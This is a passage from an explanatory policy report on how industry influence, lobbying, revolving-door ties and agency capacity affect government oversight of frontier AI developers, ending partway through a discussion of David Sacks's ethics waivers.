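# How industry ties and agency capacity shape national AI safety oversight

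## What oversight, capture and capacity mean

AI oversight is what a government does to learn how artificial intelligence is developed and used, to set conditions on that development and use, and to correct them when something goes wrong. Much of the debate about oversight concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which people can use for almost any task. A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable of these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

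This report often refers to three public bodies. In the United States, a centre inside the Commerce Department tests AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, also tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

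### Four tasks, and how each can fail

Oversight consists of writing rules, testing models, obtaining information and enforcing the rules. An invented case shows how each can go wrong. A company called Larch trains a model that can break into hospital computer networks. The country's parliament has passed a law requiring developers of "advanced" models to guard against such misuse, and a ministry has to fill in the details. The ministry defines "advanced" by the computing power used in training and sets the threshold slightly above what Larch used, so the rule doesn't cover Larch's model, although it should.

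Suppose instead that the ministry gets the figure right. Government testers have the model for four days, none of them knows how hospital networks work, and they find nothing. Larch's engineers had found the problem a month earlier, but no law requires the company to share internal results and no official knows to ask for them. Then somebody uses the model to attack a hospital. The regulator opens a case with two lawyers, while Larch has forty, and settles after eighteen months in return for the company's promise to improve.

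Getting one task right does not rescue the others. Nor does anything in the story so far explain why the government failed.

### Regulatory capture

Critics tend to offer regulatory capture as the explanation. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. If Larch's lobbyists talk the ministry into a rule that protects hospitals better, they have influenced policy, but this isn't capture because the rule serves the public interest. It also isn't capture if the ministry picks a bad figure without ever having met anybody from Larch, because industry influence didn't cause the outcome. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable, because companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack.

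The public-interest condition causes most of the difficulty in identifying capture, because people disagree about what AI rules are for. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals. Anyone who alleges capture therefore relies on some view of what a good rule would have looked like.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it weak when the public still gains from the rule, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the rule or start again. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when B − K − C falls below a cutoff, where B is the rule's benefits, K its costs, and C the value that capture destroys. The cutoff is the least net benefit that makes the rule worth having. For example, with a cutoff of zero, a testing requirement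 with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 still leaves the public 30 ahead if lobbying destroys 30 of its value, so capture is weak. If lobbying destroys 70, the public is 10 worse off and capture is strong. People who allege capture often demand that the rule be abolished, but weak capture alone does not justify that.

The modern idea of capture owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies want to use the state's power to coerce, which they lack themselves. New firms would enter to share a cash subsidy, so established firms often do better with a strict rule that keeps newcomers out. Stigler's main example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was created in 1938 and had not allowed a single new trunk airline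 to start by the time he wrote. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers had fallen steadily even though freight grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain why voters tolerate regulatory capture. Voters have little incentive to study the issue, while firms with large stakes supply campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party members.

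The theory soon looked too narrow. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators. It had also adopted consumer and environmental rules over industry's objections. Later researchers widened the theory to include companies that want weak rules or none. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases where organised firms make a rule, or its enforcement, less stringent than the legislature intended or than would best serve the public interest. They suspect that firms unite more easily behind calls for fewer rules, which could lower costs for all of them, than behind an entry barrier that helps some firms and hurts others. They judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably considerably more common than pressure to expand it.

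### Why AI companies face both charges

Critics accuse AI companies of capture in Stigler's sense and in the corrosive sense, sometimes in the same month.

The Stigler version of capture came up in a public dispute in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the major AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices, and that Congress require transparency and third-party auditing. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked without anyone's permission. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that holding out for their preferred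 rules first would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture."

An opinion column in the same conservative outlet, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a startup cannot, and that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop smaller rivals. The worry extends beyond the right. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

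The fixed-cost point is sound but limited. The size point is weaker, because legislators can use a threshold to exempt small developers as easily as to exclude them. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that high training costs and low running costs push the market for the best models towards natural monopoly, and warned that such concentration may contribute to regulatory capture. But as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees objected, if a training run already costs a billion dollars, a regulatory barrier does little more to keep rivals out.

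Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make the case for corrosive capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, accusing AI companies and governments of together weakening the rules. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to contentious readings of copyright and privacy law, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications. They say their count does not measure how much capture occurs. An article about a lobbying campaign also does not establish that the campaign worked or that it harmed the public.

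Both charges can apply to the same proposal because each critic compares it with something different. A legal duty to undergo audits is a burden compared with having no rules, especially for small firms, but it is light compared with strict licensing or heavy liability for damage. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* makes both comparisons, objecting that audits would hurt startups and that Amodei's essay leaves out product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. Anthropic's record could support either charge. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the company as friendlier to safety measures than other companies but basically opposed to regulation that went beyond transparency. A year later, its chief executive was asking for compulsory audits.

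Accusations of capture also warrant some caution. Wei and colleagues question whether some are sincere, particularly when they come from companies whose interests they serve.

### Agency capacity

Oversight can also fail because the people doing it lack the means. Agency capacity consists of money, skilled staff, legal powers, access to information, and stability.

Money pays for salaries and the computers that testers run models on. Skilled staff can tell a demanding safety test from one that any model would pass. Legal powers let an agency require documents, order changes or impose fines. An agency also needs access to information because a company may hold the only record of how its model behaved in training, and a company that shares this record voluntarily can stop sharing it. Stability means that an agency keeps its mandate, leaders and experienced people long enough to finish what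 it started.

These parts substitute poorly for one another. Even with the best testers in the world, UK AISI would have no power to order a company to fix what they found. A regulator that can impose large fines but employs no engineers will seldom know when a fine is warranted.

### Four explanations for a weak rule

In the earlier example, the ministry set its threshold slightly too high, which left Larch's model outside the law. One explanation is capture, meaning that Larch's lobbyists proposed the figure and persuaded officials to adopt it, even though it left the hospitals worse off.

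Lack of capacity would produce the same figure without any lobbying. Perhaps nobody in the ministry could judge how much computing power makes a model dangerous, so officials copied a number from an old foreign law.

Political control means that elected leaders or their aides direct what an agency does. A prime minister may intervene because they want to announce a new data centre before an election, or simply because they dislike regulation. Political control can serve industry, oppose it or do neither, and it is easy to mistake for capture when the result pleases companies. Moss and Carpenter describe two American cases. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil drilling, became a widely cited example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that industry did press the agency, but that voters and legislators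 had also pushed it in a pro-industry direction and given it potentially incompatible aims. In mine safety, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed what the regulator did, beyond any effect of the industry's efforts to influence it.

Finally, officials may have weighed the matter and reasonably decided that a light rule was better. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that existing law on negligence, contract, fraud and crime already covers most harms from new technology, and that courts can adapt it case by case. He adds that legislators who write special rules for AI have to guess where the technology is going and tend to produce laws that entrench incumbents. His argument is strongest where harms are familiar and courts can remedy them afterwards, and weaker where one failure could do more damage than any company could pay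 for. Still, when an official writes a light rule because they find his argument persuasive, the cause is not capture, a lack of resources or being overruled.

These explanations are hard to tell apart even with data, as Stigler's own evidence shows. He found that in the early 1930s US states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were shorter, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. He took this as evidence that the railways had influenced the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese suggest that states with long hauls may instead have had sparser populations, and heavy trucks pose less risk where fewer people live. Carpenter and Moss accordingly don't infer capture just because an industry benefits from a rule, since the benefit could be accidental or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

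The explanations call for different remedies. A bigger budget will not help an agency whose minister has told it to stand down, nor will stricter conflict-of-interest rules help one whose staff don't know how to test a model.

### How low capacity and industry influence reinforce each other

In practice the causes mix, and the mixture of capture and low capacity matters most for AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, asked several people in Washington about industry influence. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wanted AI companies to be regulated, not to write the regulations. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, saw the problem in government, where officials are so far behind that they often do not know what questions to ask and need industry's help to write rules that work.

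Chilukuri's diagnosis does not remove Hauser's worry, because officials who need help are easier to steer. McCarty (2017) models this formally in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*. In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm understands what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about them only by watching the firm regulate itself. As the subject grows more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm wants, even though nobody in the model takes a bribe. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears the agency will use what it learns against the firm. A hostile regulator with no expertise of its own may therefore have less self-regulation to learn from.

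Too much information can hinder an agency just as too little can. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that American administrative law does not limit what participants may submit, which gives them reason to overwhelm agencies with complex material. A well-staffed agency can work through that material, but a small one has to rely on somebody's summary, quite possibly the regulated company's.

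Companies can therefore gain by keeping an agency weak. A firm that fails to block a law may still argue against the budget or powers needed to enforce it, and this can be a form of corrosive capture. A weak agency may even suit an industry better than none. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission. He explained that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing: "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one interested lawyer expected to happen, but the letter still states the industry's motive clearly.

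Not all AI companies share that motive, at least not for every part of capacity. According to the 2025 LessWrong post, Anthropic at times recommended that governments build their own ability to evaluate models, in the same period that it opposed most rules beyond transparency. A company can, without contradiction, support well-equipped government testers and oppose giving them the legal powers to act on what they find.

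## How researchers tell capture from ordinary influence

People allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Carpenter and Moss noticed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of claims that an agency had fallen under the control of its industry, but few came with solid evidence. They compare the problem to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before the father was killed. The argument is a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him. Similarly, a company's motive for wanting a weak rule is a reason to investigate capture, but doesn't prove it.

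Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners, and for a trade body that represents them, will almost always find both. Carpenter and Moss give an example from the cotton industry. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal standard on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but American rules are also hard to change, and the public may have liked this one.

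### Carpenter's standard

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-editor David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

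The statement of the public interest has to be "defeasible", meaning that somebody could show it to be wrong. For example, "Developers should test before release whether a model can break into hospital networks" is defeasible because a critic can reply that the tests cost too much or don't work. Nobody can argue against "AI policy should be responsible", so that statement doesn't qualify.

Carpenter and Moss leave open where such a benchmark should come from, noting that some people would use the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and others a cost-benefit calculation. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency waters down a law but badly when companies helped shape the law. Much of the argument about AI concerns laws that legislatures are still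 writing.

Public opinion can fill part of the gap. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. In an experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people choose between pairs of proposals for AI rules, which vary at random in whether they aim at safety or innovation and whether government authorities or technology firms write them. Such answers can show what people want regulation to achieve, but not whether a ministry's computing threshold is too high.

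Because the standard requires intent and action, benefit to an industry is not enough by itself to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss also define capture as something that happens "consistently or repeatedly", so an agency isn't captured just because it made one bad rule.

Researchers also have to ask whether policy would have moved anyway. Coglianese points out in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends partly on what they assume would have happened otherwise. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) list several innocent reasons why decisions may line up with an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing the people who elected their bosses, they may be giving reasonable weight to some feature of the firms, or the public and the industry may want the same thing. Party loyalty is another possible reason, since a legislator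 who votes against an AI bill because the party now opposes such bills would have voted the same way without being lobbied. *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines how partisanship takes hold of a new issue, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

These requirements can be turned into a test of four questions:

1. Benchmark: what would a rule in the public interest have required, in terms specific enough to dispute?
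2. Shift: did the rule, or its enforcement, move away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wanted?
3. Action: did companies deliberately work to bring about the move?
4. Cause: without the companies' efforts, would the move have been clearly smaller or not have happened at all?

In an invented example, a company called Larch has a model that falls outside the law because a ministry set the threshold slightly too high. The benchmark is a threshold that covers the model. A lower figure in an early draft would show a shift, and a letter from Larch requesting the higher figure would show action. If the ministry's own economists had recommended the higher figure a week before the letter arrived, it would still be unclear whether Larch caused the shift.

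Partial evidence is still useful if researchers don't overstate it. Evidence that industry tried to influence a rule shows only lobbying. If a rule has shifted away from a public-interest benchmark but there is no sign that industry acted, the evidence shows a bad rule whose cause is unknown. If researchers have good evidence of both the shift and industry's action, but not that the action caused the shift, they can fairly call it suspected capture.

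Some readers find the standard too strict. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition exceptionally strict and notes that the editors themselves doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. The case they consider closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's main example, but even there they think it is hard to prove that industry pressure was responsible. They accept missing some real cases because they think false diagnoses are much more common.

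That trade-off is harder to accept for AI, where the companies hold much of the evidence. A failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen. A government also doesn't need proof of capture before it tightens its conflict-of-interest rules. Carpenter and Moss concede that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge from inconclusive data.

### Seventeen interviews from early 2024

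Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence isn't public. They conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five were with academics and researchers; six were with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation; and four were with policy experts in the EU and Britain. The team didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

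The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI. The most common answers were:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steering research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
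| Information management | Withholding or selectively releasing information | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for instance through sponsored content | 7 |

Companies set the agenda by telling policymakers that regulation would lose America an arms race with China, and by publishing voluntary safety policies that could serve as templates for law. A former congressional staffer said that companies also like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to disputing a military strategy using the military's own statistics. As an example of information management, one interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

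Most of the experts worried that industry would weaken or block rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the form of capture Stigler described. One of the three thought AI developers weren't pursuing it because they had yet to sell their products successfully, a reason that is now outdated.

Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were concerned about how much influence industry had. Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that capture had occurred. There was also little to capture yet, because the United States, Britain and the EU were not enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI at the time.

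The counts show how many interviews brought up a channel as important, not how much the channel changed policy. Almost any public argument by a company could fall under a broad category such as agenda-setting. The sample was small and not random. It included no company staff, so the study has little direct evidence of what firms intended, though two participants from Congress had been targets of corporate influence.

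The interview study's ranking of channels of influence dates from early 2024, and the part about money is the most outdated. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important then, while another expected them to become so. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported that by March 2026, AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums, were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher rules. In Europe, Euronews (2025) reported that the EU's rules on general-purpose AI would take effect in August 2025, so researchers can now study how officials apply a law as well as how they write one.

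### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure something similar on a larger scale. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Readers could take that total as a measurement of capture, so the method behind it matters.

The researchers drew 25 articles at random from a collection of 100 that they and their colleagues had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around four events: the British AI summit of 2023, the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, the Seoul summit of 2024 and the Paris summit of 2025. The team started with more than 24,000 search results, kept only those from Reuters, and filtered them by words in the headline, many of which were names such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk. They then selected relevant articles by hand and sampled from those.

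A filter with so many company names in it will favour stories in which companies are doing something. The private forum's selection was more skewed, because its members had collected articles that covered both regulation and efforts to capture the public narrative. The forum articles averaged about 3.2 instances each, against 2.3 for Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. The measured frequency of a mechanism therefore depends heavily on who chose the articles.

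Two researchers coded each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels on which they couldn't agree. This is a recognised way to handle difficult material, but a different team might well have reached a different total.

The coding scheme is also broad, since it counts exaggerating what AI can do, complaining about unfair rules, and breaking copyright or privacy law. All of these can happen without any change in policy, so the count is weak evidence that policy changed. Many of the articles do contain evidence of action, and the list of 27 mechanisms can help researchers planning a case study decide what to look for.

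The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. To judge whether 249 is a high count, somebody would have to code Reuters stories about medicines or banking in the same way, or stories about AI rules that passed despite the industry's objections. Only 11 of the 75 Reuters articles contained no mechanism, but without a comparison nobody can tell whether that reflects AI policy, political reporting in general or a broad definition of a mechanism. The rise from about two mechanisms per Reuters article around the earlier events to about three around the Paris summit is also hard to interpret, since it could mean more capture or more reporting of it. News coverage can also miss capture, because lobbying that works quietly may never produce a story.

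Birhane and colleagues say that their results don't address causal effects on regulation. The University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, also states that no causal relationship can be drawn between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, but adds that one "certainly seems to hint" at the other. In the paper's conclusion, Birhane and colleagues ask policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. That may be good advice, but it needs support from other kinds of evidence.

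### What other methods can show

No method supplies the benchmark, which a researcher has to state and defend. On the remaining three questions the methods differ a good deal.

| Method | Shift | Action | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying disclosures | No | Yes: who spent how much | No |
| Meeting registers | No | Partly: who had access | No |
| Leaked drafts and lobbying papers | Yes, with two or more drafts | Yes: what a company asked for | Partly, through timing |
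| Comparison of lobbyists' text with the law | Yes | Partly | No |
| Step-by-step case reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Partly, by testing rival explanations |
| Interviews | Partly | Partly | Weakly |
| Counts of news reports | No | Partly | No |
| Field experiments | Rarely | No | Yes, for one narrow kind of contact |

Disclosures are the easiest evidence to collect. SOMO, a research group critical of large companies, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Such figures measure effort rather than success, since a company may spend heavily because it is winning or because it is alarmed that it is losing.

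Meeting registers show whom officials met. Wei and colleagues cite one analysis which found that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry. The figure shows unequal access, but officials writing rules for an industry have good reason to meet it, and registers seldom show what anyone asked for or got. Registers also omit the salon dinners that several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

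Leaked papers give more direct evidence of what a company wanted. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI "regulatory overreach". A researcher can compare such a paper with the next draft to see whether the passages Meta disliked were changed. If they were, the timing would be consistent with influence by Meta, though other companies and national governments may have wanted the same changes. Leaks are also selective, because somebody chose what to release.

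Comparing texts makes the search for influence more systematic. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a student thesis at Lund University, used computer-assisted analysis to study interest groups' success in the consultation on the EU AI Act. This method doesn't rely on lobbyists' own accounts of their success, which they have reasons to exaggerate or play down. Comments on proposed American rules offer similar material, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how they introduce evidence to regulators. But similar wording doesn't establish influence, because lobbyists may request what officials already plan to do, or both may have borrowed a phrase from the same technical standard.

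Researchers can answer more of the test with process tracing, which means reconstructing a case step by step, than with any other method in the table. They build a timeline of drafts, meetings and changes of position, then ask which explanation fits the order of events. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, applies this method to the AI Act. Large American companies were already lobbying hard before June 2023, but EU lawmakers kept their strict proposals. European firms such as Mistral then entered the debate, and France, Germany and Italy changed their positions. By December 2023, the lawmakers had given up many of those proposals. Wang concludes that the European firms mattered more than the American ones.

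The reasoning is sound, because pressure that was present both before and after a change cannot explain the change by itself. But it doesn't show that the three governments moved because Mistral and others asked them to. They may have wanted a European AI industry for their own reasons, which would make this a case of political control.

Interviews can help separate such explanations, since participants sometimes know why a minister changed course, but their judgments about whether capture occurred are less trustworthy. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data from 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that those who lose a policy fight are more likely to call the process captured. Researchers should therefore ask participants what happened before asking whether they consider it capture.

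### The missing causal studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated how much company influence changed a particular AI rule. The randomised experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* measures only how the public reacts to proposals.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the closest experiment on AI policy, which tested how American state legislators respond to different ways of presenting AI. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, sending some a story and others expert information, and tracked who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Stories drew as much engagement as expert information. This is causal evidence about attention, which matters for agenda-setting. However, clicks are weak evidence of how legislators would vote, and the sender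 wasn't a company with money at stake.

Experiments outside AI give some reason to doubt that lobbying always works. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four, conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. Legislators who received policy expertise from a lobbyist were no more likely to change their public positions. The same expertise had an effect when it came from a legislative staffer. Legislators evidently discount what lobbyists tell them, at least when they know who is talking. But the bills in these experiments had already been drafted, and the lobbyists offered information without campaign money or the prospect of a job. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that companies have the most influence very early, before anyone has written a proposal.

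Researchers can't randomly assign companies to lobby some governments and leave others alone. They could compare similar AI bills in states where companies lobbied heavily and states where they didn't, but companies probably lobby most where a strict bill stands a good chance of passing. The comparison could then make lobbying look ineffective even if it had weakened every bill companies targeted. A convincing study would need lobbying to differ between states for reasons unrelated to the bills, such as a company opening its state lobbying offices on a schedule set before anyone had proposed the bills.

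## Personal ties between AI companies and officials

The effects of personal ties are easier to measure than those of lobbying, at least in older agencies, where records show who decided each case and where that person worked next. Research on those agencies helps in judging two recent American cases that seem to conflict. David Sacks advised President Trump on AI while holding hundreds of technology investments. Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

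### How a tie could change a decision

In the Larch example, suppose the official who sets the computing-power threshold owns 0.1% of the company, which is worth $2 billion, and a strict threshold would cut its value by 5%. The strict rule would cost her $100,000. Even if she isn't corrupt, she may read warnings about strict rules more sympathetically than warnings about lax ones. She can remove this conflict of interest by selling her shares or leaving the decision to a colleague.

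The hope of a later job can affect her even if she has no financial stake in Larch. She expects to leave government in two years, and Larch is one of the few companies that would pay well for what she knows. She may go easy on Larch to avoid annoying it. But Larch might prefer to hire somebody who has mastered the rules, in which case tough, competent work would give her the best chance of being hired.

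Private access can influence an official without any reward. If Larch's chief executive sees her every month and hospital managers never do, she hears his account first and most often, and nobody in the room can point out what he has left out. A shared outlook is even harder to notice. After ten years at Larch, she may sincerely believe that strict rules do more harm than good, while having no financial interest to declare.

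Those ten years might also make her the best person for the job, because she would know what Larch's models can do and which internal results to ask for. Governments can remove an official's financial stake without losing the official's expertise. The official's outlook is harder to remove, because it comes from the same experience as the expertise.

### Evidence from patents, securities and banks

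The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and linked some of those examiners to the law firms that later hired them. These firms file applications for inventors and pay much better than the patent office. Examiners who left for such firms had granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

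Within each technical speciality, the patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so better applications probably don't explain why examiners were more generous to their future employers. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might equally have hoped to work. Their leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring and faded in recessions. The patents they granted to future employers received 21–27% fewer citations on average, which suggests that they were approving weaker applications.

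Securities enforcement looks different. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been the toughest enforcers. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile in how often the firm defended such clients was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the lawyer had charged the company's chief executive personally.

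However, on some measures enforcement was weaker among SEC lawyers based in Washington, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues also couldn't study the cases that the SEC never brought, where a lawyer could do a favour with the least risk of being noticed.

Bank supervision gives some further support to the expertise account. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was severe, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. They suggest that people learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge, which gives officials a reason to make rules more complicated than necessary. They admit that the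 evidence is rough, because sector-wide staff movements can't show whether a particular examiner was lenient with a particular bank.

They also found that bank regulators were leaving sooner, a problem for agency capacity. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best educated left soonest.

All three studies identify people by jobs they took later. This is a weakness, because an employer may have hired an official whose decisions it already liked. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, avoided this problem by studying a federal restriction that depends on pay. For a year after leaving, officials whose basic pay had reached a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their old agency on anyone else's behalf. In payroll records covering 22 million federal employees, salaries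 bunched just below the threshold in 33 agencies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 to avoid the restriction. When the restriction was extended to the SEC, its lawyers above the threshold increased their enforcement, as one would expect if the prospect of outside jobs had been holding them back.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier SEC study. Ambitious lawyers could be tougher than their colleagues but still less tough than they would have been without the prospect of an outside job.

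Patent examiners and trial lawyers probably differ partly because of what a future employer can see. A trial lawyer displays skill by winning a hard case in public, while an examiner's rejection mostly creates work for the firm that receives it. Both situations could arise in AI oversight. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw that a developer's own staff missed has shown a skill that developers pay for. An official who quietly accepts a narrower definition in a draft rule is closer to the patent examiner. There are also far fewer frontier developers than law firms, so an official who offends one loses a larger share of possible jobs.

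This evidence does not make a strong case for banning moves between agencies and industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restrictions could deter talented people from joining the agency, and that the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, extending the one-year restriction to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%.

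### David Sacks and the two waivers

Evidence about examiners and trial lawyers is of little use for understanding a presidential adviser who remains an active investor. Sacks, an early executive at PayPal, co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. In December 2024 Trump named him White House adviser, or "czar", for AI and cryptocurrency, and Sacks kept his position at Craft.

A federal criminal statute, 18 USC 208, bars executive branch officials from taking part in particular government matters that would directly and predictably affect their finances. An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stay out of the matter or obtain an ethics waiver. To grant the kind of waiver Sacks received, the appointing authority must find the official's financial interest "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

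Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary expert who works no more than 130 days in any 365. Such employees can keep receiving private pay, but the conflict statute still applies to them. In a letter published in September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. Craft said Sacks divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it. The Revolving Door Project objects that such employees count their own days and that nobody can remove one who exceeds the limit.

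The first waiver, from March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. The second covered AI, and *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (TechCrunch, 2025) dates it to June. By then, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). In the crypto waiver, the White House reasoned that the related private investments he kept made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) gives his estimated net worth as $2 billion, 3.8% of which would be $76 million.

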